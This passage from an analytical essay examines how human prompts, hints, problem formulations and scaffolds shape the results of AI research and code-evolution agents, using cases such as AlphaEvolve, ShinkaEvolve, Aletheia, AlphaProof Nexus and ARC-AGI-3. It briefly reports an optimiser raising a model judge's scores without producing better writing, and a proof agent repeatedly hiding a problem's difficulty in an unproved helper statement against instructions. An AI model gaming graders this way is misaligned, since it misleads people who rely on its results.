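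Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the same papers would still have existed, but alongside others and at a greater total cost. Huang and Yang defend their hints in a similar way. Lu and colleagues are right that the papers would have existed, but somebody had to recognise which outputs were worth submitting, and checking whether code implements an idea takes expertise. The one-in-three success rate is for papers that experts had selected, so it overstates the quality of the system's typical output.

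The quality of the papers depends on the language model as well as the scaffold. When Lu and colleagues put newer models into the system, their automated reviewer gave the papers higher scores.

### Instruction files and changes made during a run

Karpathy's *autoresearch* prescribes far less. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reader's notes on the repository, compares program.md to a brief for a graduate student. According to these notes, the file describes the loop of edits and five-minute runs and tells the agent to fix easy bugs, give up on fundamentally broken ideas and never stop to ask a human. Nearly all of this is procedure, and none of it suggests a particular improvement to try.

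The domain knowledge is in the code the agent starts from, train.py, which is about 630 lines long and already contains a full language model, an optimizer and a training loop. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the results of a run with 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. For example, the agent halved the batch size, doubled one learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008, and shortened the stretch of text that some of the model's layers could look back over. None of these ideas came from the notes' version of program.md, but most of them changed the value of a setting already in the code. Karpathy's code had narrowed the search to a design in which such adjustments improve results, and anyone who read only program.md would miss that contribution.

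A different difficulty arises when a researcher changes the instructions during a run, as happened in one on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher described the problem in a file called TASK.md, prompted Claude to follow the instructions in it, and used a plugin to restart the model each time it finished. Claude worked in sprints, each ending in a report. The prompt was one line long, but TASK.md had a section of ideas to try, which the researcher kept editing during the run in response to earlier sprints. Each new sprint read the latest version of the file.

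The researcher described this procedure openly, and it is a legitimate way to do research, but the final version of TASK.md is not the prompt that produced the results. An idea may have been in the file before Claude tried it, or the researcher may have added it because of results from an earlier sprint. Telling these apart requires comparing dated copies of the file from every sprint with the reports. The researcher thought a great strength of such models was their broad knowledge, which lets them try ideas that a specialist in another field would miss. That may well be true of this run, but the final file is not enough to confirm it.

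### Self-reports at a conference for AI authors

Most research that involves AI comes without published prompts, and readers have to rely on what the human authors report. Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, collected such reports in a standard form. The conference required an AI system as first author of every paper and used language models as reviewers. Each submission had to include a checklist in which the human co-authors placed four stages of the work in one of four categories:

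- A: people contributed at least 95%
- B: people contributed 50–95%
- C: AI contributed 50–95%
- D: AI contributed at least 95%

The stages were developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals for the 253 complete submissions, of which the organisers accepted 48. In 56.7% of submissions, AI did most of the work at every stage. If the disclosures are accurate, people contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, where a short instruction can redirect a whole project, than to analysis and writing.

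Papers with category D at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The 14.9% fits 7 of 47 accepted papers. The overall rate would predict 11, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. Papers with mostly AI work at every stage made up almost the same share of accepted papers, 55.3%, as of submissions. The review process also complicates the comparison, because only papers with a high enough average score from three language models reached a human expert.

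More fundamentally, the categories rely on percentages, and nobody can say what 95% of a hypothesis is. If people measure their share by time or word count, a single sentence of advice will almost always round down to zero. Even with the sentence that told AlphaEvolve how many points a Nikodym set could leave out, that project would have stayed in category D. Authors also had a reason to report a large AI share, because the conference was for AI-led work.

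Their free-text comments are more informative than the percentages. One group wrote that the model "struggled to generate novel or complex experimental ideas beyond the templates" it had received. This is direct testimony that the model's ideas stayed close to the material people supplied, but those who chose to comment on weaknesses may not be typical.

### Grading autonomy in mathematics

Google DeepMind has proposed a more detailed record for mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, present Aletheia, an agent that generates a proof, checks it and revises it until its verifier approves or it runs out of attempts. They grade each result on two scales. A letter gives the division of labour:

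- H: the core mathematics is human, and the AI's contribution is minor.
- C: both sides contributed something essential.
- A: the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The significance of the result is rated from 0, for an exercise, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. Rating significance separately from autonomy is sensible because a system can be fully autonomous on a trivial problem. Feng and colleagues grade several of Aletheia's solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős as A0, and their best autonomous result as A2, meaning publishable. They give none of their results a 3 or a 4.

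The grades come with "Human-AI Interaction Cards", which are far more informative than a percentage. They list who supplied what, in order, and link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the A2 paper, on certain constants in arithmetic geometry, is very short. A person asked for the constants for one family of groups, and Aletheia returned a correct solution. The person then asked about two more families, and Aletheia solved those with the same tools. The card for a paper on independent sets in graphs, graded C2, shows more collaboration. Gemini Deep Think proved an initial inequality, people asked for a harder extension, Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and people worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

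The card for the A2 paper begins with the question, however, so neither the card nor the letter A reflects how the question was chosen, which was part of the research. The problem came from earlier work by human mathematicians, and the team gave it to Aletheia only after an earlier Gemini system had solved a special case in an internal test. Feng and colleagues say that successes are rare and that a good sense of what the system can do may be important for finding them. The AI made no progress on its own on most of the research-level problems in the wider test that led to this paper.

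The paper itself reports some of the failures that the cards leave out. In a run on 700 open Erdős problems, human graders were able to classify 200 candidate solutions. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and only 13 (6.5%) correct under the intended reading of the problem. Without these figures, a set of cards for successful results would make the system look much better than it ordinarily performs.

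Other people can also use published prompts to repeat the work, provided the archive is stable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cites one dated snapshot of DeepMind's archive because the company has added to it since the first release and because the archive includes two outputs that Aletheia did not produce.

Other groups have their own autonomy scales, including those in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). All three scales have a level 4, but they differ considerably in how much of the work humans do at that level.

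| Scale | What people still supply at level 4 |
|---|---|
| *The Agentic Researcher* | A research idea, a plan, promising directions and periodic corrections |
| *ZGCM-1* | Objectives and constraints |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | A broad domain, within which the system forms its own questions |

A 4 on DeepMind's scale is unrelated to autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses a fifth scheme, which places both versions of the AI Scientist at level 2 of 4 because people still verify and accept the results. Lu and colleagues describe the same system as automating research from end to end. The two descriptions are compatible, since Lu and colleagues are describing who does the steps and the level reflects who has authority over them, but a reader who saw only one label could easily be misled.

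A single level for a whole project also averages over very different tasks. The developers of ZGCM-1, a language model for mathematics and search, graded their own use of AI task by task. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, while designing the architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2 and never rose above 3. People at Agents4Science also kept more of the early design work, though both sets of grades are self-assessments.

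The ACORN checklist (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026), released in November 2026, comes closest to recording what the sparse autoencoder run left out. Its 17 core items and 5 optional ones cover the instructions that people gave during the project, who made each decision, and where the human agreed or disagreed with the agent. The agent drafts the answers from its conversation history with the researchers, who then correct and approve them. This history is a better source than memory, and it may contain prompts that the researchers tried and abandoned. But the agent is summarising its own contribution, and researchers can choose whether to publish the transcripts that others could use to check the summary. Even a full transcript cannot show what the agent would have done without a given instruction. Testing that requires deleting the instruction and running the agent again, as Huang and Yang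 did with their two hints.

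## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the model

Gideoni and colleagues tested code evolution, the family of methods that includes AlphaEvolve. They kept the language models and the budget the same, or nearly the same, and varied the prompt, the problem formulation and the search method. They concluded that the choices people make before a search begins usually matter more than the search method.

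### Code evolution and two simple baselines

Code evolution systems share AlphaEvolve's basic loop, in which a language model rewrites earlier programs and a verifier scores the new versions. The system favours high-scoring programs when choosing which to rewrite, but keeps some variety, and repeats the loop until the budget runs out.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI with tens of adjustable settings. For example, it divides its programs into separate subpopulations, and it can ask for edits to part of a file instead of a full rewrite. Gideoni did some of the work as an intern at Sakana, and one of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with its runs, so careless use of the more complex system is unlikely to explain the results.

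They compared it with two baselines. Independent random sampling gives the model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program, so no attempt can build on another. Sequential conditioned sampling works in rounds of 20 programs. From the second round on, the prompt also includes three randomly chosen programs from the previous round that ran without errors, along with their scores. The method restarts after ten rounds, and six such trials produce 1,200 programs. The defining feature of code evolution is that it favours high-scoring programs during the search, and neither baseline does this.

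The main comparison used nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Each method could spend $20 per problem on Gemini 2.5 models, and all of them received the same prompts, with minimal domain knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues report that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling on six. Separating the ties gives a more modest picture:

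| Baseline | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, so several problems could have landed in a different column by chance. The models also differed slightly, since ShinkaEvolve mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro with two cheaper versions while the baselines used only Pro.

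The baselines can also beat ShinkaEvolve and still fall far short of the best known result. One problem is to fit as many non-overlapping spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, with each one touching it. Both baselines fitted 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve fitted 402, but mathematicians already knew how to fit 592, and AlphaEvolve had found a way to fit 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more domain knowledge, so the comparison does not show whether its search method helped.

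Still, the independent baseline helps show how much a scaffold contributes. It has almost no scaffold, so its results come from the model, a plain task statement and many attempts. On the four problems where it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, there is little reason to credit ShinkaEvolve's scaffold with the result.

### Two prompts for packing circles

The effect of the prompt is easiest to see in the circle-packing problem. The task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a 1-by-1 square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution gives two coordinates and a radius for each circle, or 78 numbers in total.

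The minimal prompt tells the model it is a programmer who specialises in numerical optimisation. It states the problem, specifies the name and output of the function the model should write, includes code that checks a packing for overlaps, and gives a time limit. It does not describe what a good packing looks like.

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt casts the model as an expert mathematician and adds a good deal of advice:

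- The best known sum of radii is 2.635, and the model should try to beat it.
- The circles should probably differ in size, with larger ones in the centre and smaller ones near the edges.
- A purely hexagonal pattern may work badly at the edges, so a hybrid may be better, with some circles placed deliberately in the corners and along the sides.
- The optimisation routine is critical, and a standard software library can work out the radii once the centres are fixed.

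Like the Nikodym hint, the figure of 2.635 shows only how good an answer can be. The advice about radii supplies part of a method. Suppose the centres are fixed and d is the distance between the centres of circles i and j. The two circles do not overlap if rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ d, and a circle stays inside the square if its radius is at most the distance from its centre to the nearest side. These conditions and the sum to be maximised are all linear in the radii, so linear programming, a standard algorithm, can find the best radii exactly. The search then has to find only the 52 coordinates of the centres.

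These two prompts produced the results mentioned earlier. All three runs with expert hints succeeded, as did one of the three without. Gideoni and colleagues changed only the prompt, and they counted a run as a success if it reached the best bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published.

Six runs are weak evidence. Four succeeded, and the two that failed both used the minimal prompt. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the prompt made no difference. In that case, the two failures would be equally likely to fall on any of the 15 pairs of runs, and in 3 of those pairs both runs used the minimal prompt. The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/15 = 0.2, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if all three runs with the minimal prompt had failed and all three with the other prompt had succeeded, the p-value would have been 1/20, which only just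 reaches the threshold. Six runs per prompt with the same success rates would have given about 0.03.

The result agrees with the Nikodym runs, so a real effect is more plausible than the p-value alone suggests. But the two prompts differ in many ways, so the experiment cannot show which piece of advice helped.

### When a prompt suits only one method

Gideoni and colleagues then gave the expert prompt to the two baselines, and both did worse than with the minimal prompt.

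| Method | Minimal prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Best bound in 1 of 3 runs | Best bound in 3 of 3 runs |
| Independent random sampling | 2.632 | 2.626 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 2.6359 | 2.621 |

They suspect that the prompt's writers ran ShinkaEvolve, looked at its mistakes and added instructions to prevent them. Such instructions help most with the mistakes of the system that inspired them. In their example, one method makes error A 50% of the time and error B 50%, while another makes error A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. A warning against error A helps the first method much more, and it may distract the second from its main problem, error C. The explanation is plausible, but they give only one figure for each baseline with the expert prompt, so some of the decline may be due to chance.

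A different kind of help, code in the prompt, did work for the independent sampling baseline. In an earlier version of the study, the prompt included a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly, and with 1,000 samples the baseline found the same best packing as ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve has an approximate version of this function by default, so its runs with the "minimal" prompt probably still drew on some expert knowledge in the code.

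Gideoni and colleagues recommend that researchers use the same language models, domain knowledge and search spaces when they compare search methods. Many published comparisons have used different prompts for different methods, or copied a competing method's score from an earlier paper without repeating that paper's set-up. In such comparisons, one method may score higher only because it had a better prompt.

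Giving every method the same prompt can still favour one of them. If every method had used the expert prompt, ShinkaEvolve would have looked clearly superior, whereas the minimal prompt produced a near tie. A minimal prompt is the safer common choice because it contains less advice that could be tailored to one method. Running every method with every prompt is better still, because it shows whether the ranking depends on the prompt. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on performance would instead put equal effort into tuning a prompt for each method.

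### Expert advice to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's users also found that advice helped much more on some problems than on others. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for sequences of numbers that give a good lower bound on the constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which limits how large the local averages of a function can be. Mathematicians have already proved that the constant is about 1.5675. When asked for a general pattern, AlphaEvolve quickly reached 1.5 and then made no progress. After the researchers gave it hints, including some about a construction from the literature, it reached about 1.533 with sequences that were essentially variations on the hints.

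Advice made no visible difference on another classical problem, the Hausdorff–Young inequality, where the best function is a bell curve. Georgiev and colleagues tried prompts with different amounts of context, and AlphaEvolve always proposed the bell curve immediately or after one or two rounds. The model apparently recognised the inequality and so, like model B in the earlier table, did not need the advice.

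The most widely useful advice was to write a program that searches for a good mathematical object, such as a set of points, instead of one that outputs the object directly. Georgiev and colleagues usually asked for a search that started from the best object found so far and ran within a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. They report that this produced much better results. One call to the model could then start a search through millions of candidates that took little compute. The people who ran AlphaEvolve had this idea, and the system applied it to many problems.

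### Changing the search space

The person who formulates a problem also decides which answers a system can consider. Gideoni and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on an uncertainty inequality. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of these distances cannot be smaller than some constant C. Nobody knows C exactly, but every function in the class gives an upper bound on it, so the aim is to find a function with a small product.

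AlphaEvolve's formulation considers only functions made by multiplying a bell curve by a particular kind of polynomial, and the system chooses three coefficients. Mathematicians had already obtained a bound of 0.3523 in this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved it to 0.3521.

The researchers then changed the formulation by rescaling the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and allowing four more terms, which gave the systems a larger class of functions to search. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement of 0.0039 is roughly twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching within the old formulation. Within each formulation, the three quite different methods reached the same value, which suggests that the formulation set the limit.

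The new bound was not a record. Georgiev and colleagues used another family of polynomials and let AlphaEvolve choose where they touch zero. Their bound improved from 0.3283 with six such points to 0.3216 with twelve, but mathematicians had announced a better bound of 0.3102. The proposed structure of the best function suggests that it may lie outside the families AlphaEvolve searched. If so, a person would have to change the formulation again to reach it.

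Gideoni and colleagues also made some search spaces smaller. When they capped each circle's radius at 0.1, all three methods found packings whose radii totalled 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the cap. The cap was bound to lower the total, because good packings use radii of up to about 0.13. The more informative finding is that the simple and complex methods again reached the same value.

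That agreement does not hold for every problem. In the main comparison, the three methods got different results on the sphere problem and several others, so the search method can still matter within a $20 budget. But the formulation, as well as the prompt, can explain a good result. No system in the test could choose its own class of functions, so the 0.3521 and 0.3482 results don't show whether a model could have chosen a better one.

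### Noisy scores and the choice of scaffold

Code evolution can also design scaffolds for other models. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students with 30 questions a year. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS each generated dozens of scaffolds, selected the one that scored highest on the 2024 questions, and tested it on the 2025 questions.

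Every selected scaffold lost more than ten percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. Majority voting, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is used, lost only about five points. It also scored higher on the 2025 questions than all the scaffolds from the original searches. The selected scaffolds' 2024 scores also fell when the researchers evaluated them ten times per question instead of three, so part of the original success had been luck.

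A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations of each question. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, so with three evaluations the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. If a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds, the highest score will on average be about five points too high. The 2025 contest was probably also harder, which would explain the five-point drop for majority voting. Together, these two effects are about as large as the drop in the selected scaffolds' scores.

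The remedy is to test promising scaffolds again before choosing one. Independent sampling with re-evaluation of its most promising candidates found a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. This clearly improved on the earlier searches but still did not beat the simplest scaffold available. The systems that designed the scaffolds used different language models, so this part of the study compares search methods less reliably than the mathematical part.

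Feedback mattered more in machine learning competitions on Kaggle. Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with AIDE, an agent designed for such competitions, and gave each method 24 hours per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six of ten competitions, but independent sampling matched or beat it in only two. Both baselines also needed an extra step in which the model used error messages to repair its code, because the first version of a program almost never ran.

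Researchers can vary two parts of these agents separately. The search policy determines which earlier attempt to work on next. The operators are the prompted model calls that draft, repair or improve a program. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of search strategies, describes AIDE's policy as improving the best working program and sometimes repairing a randomly chosen broken one. AIRA, an agent by Toledo and colleagues, uses a form of tree search that balances promising attempts against less explored ones.

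*AIRA2* (2026) identifies fixed, single-turn operators as a limit on what a better search policy can achieve, and replaces them with agents that can take several steps and debug their own code. Its system also runs more experiments in parallel and evaluates them more reliably. It achieved an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. Removing any one of the three changes lowered performance, so some complexity does help. *AIRA2* also attributes the apparent overfitting in earlier work to noisy evaluations, which agrees with the AIME result.

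Random variation can also hide differences between whole agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared seven agents on 18 machine learning tasks, with three runs each. The gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between runs, so their exact order is weak evidence of which is better.

### Simple loops for formal proofs

Formal mathematics, where a program verifies every step of a proof, provides another test of simple methods. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems posed by Erdős. The most elaborate agent solved nine. It combined Gemini 3.1 Pro, the separately trained theorem prover AlphaProof, and an evolving population of partial proofs that other model calls ranked.

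The basic agent did not use AlphaProof or the shared population. In each attempt, Gemini edited a proof written in Lean, the Lean compiler reported errors, and Gemini tried again. If a session ended with gaps in the proof, the agent left the next session a note on what it had learned. With 100 independent attempts per problem, the agent solved all nine.

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the nine problems because the elaborate agent had solved them. This favored the elaborate agent and makes the basic agent's success more striking. The team did not report running the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so its overall success rate is unknown. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others.

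One common failure of the elaborate agent was to move the whole difficulty of a problem into an unproved helper statement that meant nearly the same thing as the original. It kept doing this even when Tsoukalas and colleagues explicitly told it not to in the prompt. The compiler still prevented such proofs from passing as complete.

In other experiments, adding search to the same model produced large gains. *ProofEvolve* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of the problems on two proof benchmarks with 16 attempts and no search. Three search systems built around the same model solved 46% to 58% on average across three benchmarks. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22.2% of a set of formal statements alone and 66.0% within an early version of AlphaProof Nexus. However, AlphaProof alone proved 48.7%, so much of that gain could have come from adding this second trained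 system.

These results are compatible with the basic agent's success, because a loop with compiler feedback is very different from 16 separate attempts. As in the Kaggle competitions, the model benefits greatly from seeing its errors and trying again. The case for a more elaborate agent is weaker, at least on the nine Erdős problems.

### More than forty prompts for one task

In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) studied prompts much more intensively on a single task while taking part in a competition on algebraic laws. The laws apply to a magma, any set with an operation that combines two elements into one. Given two laws, the model must decide whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. A single magma that obeys only the first law proves that the answer is no, while proving yes requires a general argument.

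Entrants could write up to 10 kilobytes of advice for the model. Over five weeks, Cázares tried more than 40 versions, mostly on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The best one starts with an instruction to look for laws that force all elements to be equal. One such law is x = y⋆z. Since x can be any element while y and z stay fixed, there can be only one element. Every other law then holds, so the answer is yes. If the model finds no such law, it is supposed to consult a table of small magmas that might serve as counterexamples.

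The gains on Cázares's own test were large, but the best prompt did not improve the score on the competition's official benchmark.

| Prompt | Own test, 400 problems | Official benchmark, 20 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 59.75% | 56.3% |
| Earlier version | 71.8% | 65.3% |
| Best version | 79.25% | 55.5% |

These scores are imprecise because there were only 20 official problems. But on a second official set, both versions scored below the model without advice, and other entrants' prompts also did much better on one set than on the other. One scored 99.0% on the second set and 56.3% on the first. Another, which its author had named "hard3_overfitted", scored 81.3% on the first and 51.0% on the second. Someone who saw only the better score for either prompt would have concluded that it greatly improved the model's algebra.

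A prompt tuned on one set of problems can therefore be as specialised as one tuned for one search method. The proportion of yes and no answers in the set can be enough to make a prompt's score misleading. An early version of Cázares's prompt had a rule that rejected many implications because of their form. The prompt scored 78.3% on a set where 65% of the answers were no, but on a balanced set the rule wrongly rejected 51% of the true implications.

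Longer prompts were not reliably better either. The longest, at 4,878 bytes, scored 54% in a test on 50 problems, lower than the model scored without advice. When Cázares combined two prompts with complementary strengths, the combined prompt scored close to their average on both kinds of problem. Small changes also had large effects, but many of these tests used only 20 to 50 problems, and repeated runs of the same prompt differed by several points.

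### Prompts for creative writing

People often ask a model for originality at length, hoping to get more original ideas. Morain and Ventura (2025), in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, tested whether this works for jokes, poems, six-word stories and very short fiction. They compared three prompts on GPT-4o, which were a basic request, a prompt they had refined by hand, and a prompt from OPRO, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score. They also gave the basic request to DeepSeek's R1, but that comparison changes the model as well as the way it works.

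The survey drew 189 responses. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 means a text ranked first, the basic prompt averaged 2.74, the handwritten one 2.52 and the OPRO prompt 2.15. Only the OPRO prompt was significantly worse than the others. When people rated each text separately for quality, novelty and creativity, the three prompts scored almost the same.

OPRO optimised its prompts for scores that GPT-4o itself awarded, and those scores were poor predictors of what people liked. GPT-4o overrated texts from OPRO prompts by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.19 for texts from basic prompts. The optimisation raised GPT-4o's scores without producing writing that people preferred. A research agent that relies on a language model to judge its ideas could fail in the same way.

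The optimised prompts also supplied some of the creative content. OPRO's prompt for short fiction specifies a story told by a raindrop, in a world where rain holds the memories of people who have walked beneath it. GPT-4o wrote both the prompt and the story, but the premise came from the prompt, so an evaluator would be wrong to credit it to the final model call. OPRO's prompts also led to less varied writing than the basic prompts across the four kinds of text. The study covers short entertainment, so it is only indirect evidence about scientific ideas, which have to be correct as well as new.

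### Whether a stronger model would need the help

When an experiment changes only the prompt and repeats each condition often enough, the difference in results is the causal effect of the prompt on that model and task. The effect on another model may be quite different. With gpt-oss-120b, one of Cázares's longer prompts scored slightly higher than no advice, but it made the smaller Llama 3.3 70B answer "no" to every question. A prompt of only 289 bytes worked better for Llama.

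The history of AlphaProof Nexus gives some support to the idea that stronger models need less help. When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned their large run, simple loops had performed poorly on competition problems, so they chose the elaborate agent. By their later comparison, newer models had made the simple loop competitive. They expect the elaborate agent's remaining advantage to shrink further. The same simple loop with two smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine problems, so a simple scaffold works only if the model is good enough.

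*OEIS Open* (2026) suggests the same. It tested language models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, 9% of which AlphaProof Nexus had proved. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, at a similar cost. But both the models and the scaffolds differ from those of AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

A more direct test runs an old and a new model in the same two scaffolds. *MARS* (2026) did this on Kaggle competitions with AIDE and AIRA-dojo, the software for Toledo and colleagues' agents. These are the shares of runs that would have won a medal:

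| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| AIRA-dojo | 20.0% | 31.1% |

The better scaffold's lead grew from about 4 points with the older model to 13 with the newer one. Part of the reason may be that AIDE suited the newer model badly, since its share of valid submissions fell from 68.9% to 55.6%, while AIRA-dojo's rose from 82.2% to 97.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few runs, but they are a reason not to assume that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve.

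The same design would work for expert prompts, with each model attempting the task with and without the advice. Gideoni and colleagues tried the circle-packing advice only on Gemini 2.5 models, so their runs don't show whether a stronger model would find the best packing every time from the task statement alone.

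## Tests of hand-built scaffolds on unseen tasks

A scaffold that does well on one set of problems may do much worse on another. Gideoni and colleagues found this when they selected scaffolds on one year's AIME questions and tested them on another year's. The usual safeguard is to test on held-out tasks, which the designers had not seen when they built the scaffold. The ARC Prize Foundation ran such a test while developing ARC-AGI-3, its collection of small computer games.

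ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on games, not on research tasks such as writing a proof, running an experiment on real data or writing a paper. It is relevant here because the ARC Prize Foundation had to decide whether a score achieved with a hand-built scaffold is evidence about the model, and tested this directly.

### Games without instructions

In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the coloured shapes stand for or how to win. It has to try actions, guess the rules from what changes, work out the likely goal and plan how to reach it.

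Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from books helps very little. They published 25 games and kept two more sets of 55 games each hidden. They use the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and the fully private set for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, not on how much it thinks. If a human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for unusually short solutions. The value of h comes from the upper-median tester, for example the third best of five who finished. If h is 10, an agent that needs 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%. An agent that needs 100 would score (10/100)² = 1% by the formula, but official runs stop at five times the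 human number, so it would run out of actions at 50 and score nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that plays the first level as well as a human and then gets stuck scores 6.7%.

The Foundation often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The average tester scored much lower than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that this average was 48% on the public games.

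### Why the official leaderboard excludes scaffolds

The Foundation wants its official leaderboard to show how close models are to general intelligence, which it takes to be the ability to handle problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. It worries about two ways of getting a high score without that ability.

In task-specific overfitting, someone who knows the public games builds an agent and then tests it on the same games. To show how little such a score means, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. In domain-specific overfitting, which is subtler, people prepare an agent for this kind of game in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or by writing suitable strategies into its scaffold. Such an agent could do well even on hidden games without being better at anything else. The Foundation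 writes that the benchmark is not meant to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" such a system. It compares the test it wants to testing a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing.

At launch, every model therefore got the same five-sentence system prompt and no tools. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three sentences tell the model to reply with an exact action, and state that only the last action in its reply counts and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

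Almost all of this short prompt describes the task and format, but the last sentence also bears on strategy, since a model that understands it can leave itself notes. The Foundation later reworded the prompt to emphasize this point. The new version explicitly invites models to carry context forward, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a copy of the Foundation's announcement from about the start of June.

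Scaffolds have their own community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores on the public games. The Foundation does not check these scores by default and cautions against treating them as progress towards general intelligence, though it considers better scaffolds economically valuable. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of the page from May, lists a score of 5.2% for the Foundation's own entry, a version of the OpenClaw agent adapted to the games and allowed to keep a memory and run code. Memory and code alone were evidently not enough to solve the games at that point.

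### The transfer test

For the early test, the Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the scaffolds with the same model on the full public set, which the researchers could not yet see.

On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

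One of the Foundation's two conclusions was that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grid and send moves through the ordinary interface, because with the right strategy it played TR87 almost as efficiently as a human. This is convincing for TR87, and it means that an unreadable format did not cause the earlier 0.0%.

The two published results do not quite fit the other conclusion, that engineered scaffolds are no use for measuring progress towards general intelligence because their performance on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The 97.1% was a success on a held-out game, since TR87 was not one of the three games that the researchers worked from. Transfer was uneven, but it is hard to tell how uneven because the Foundation gives figures for only two games and no average over the rest.

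The test also does not show which part of the scaffold helped. The Foundation attributes the result on TR87 to a "handcrafted strategy", but a scaffold can help by keeping a better record of what has happened. Separating the two effects would have required a third condition with the same memory and tools but no advice on how to play.

Later results from the competition are a larger test of transfer, because the Foundation scores entries on hidden games. The first-round results were not encouraging for scaffold builders. One of the three winning notebooks had a good deal of extra machinery, but ARC Prize reports that its best run had all of it switched off. The notebook's author also found that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard results.

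By December, purpose-built systems were doing far better. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. That score would be very hard to explain if strategies could not carry over to unseen games. But the systems may still be overfitted to the domain, as the Foundation feared, because the entrants had spent months preparing for this kind of game. Testing on hidden games can show that a scaffold works only on particular games, but not that it works only on games of this kind. Similarly, testing a research agent on new machine learning topics would show whether its prompts are too specific to the old topics, but not how well it would do in chemistry.

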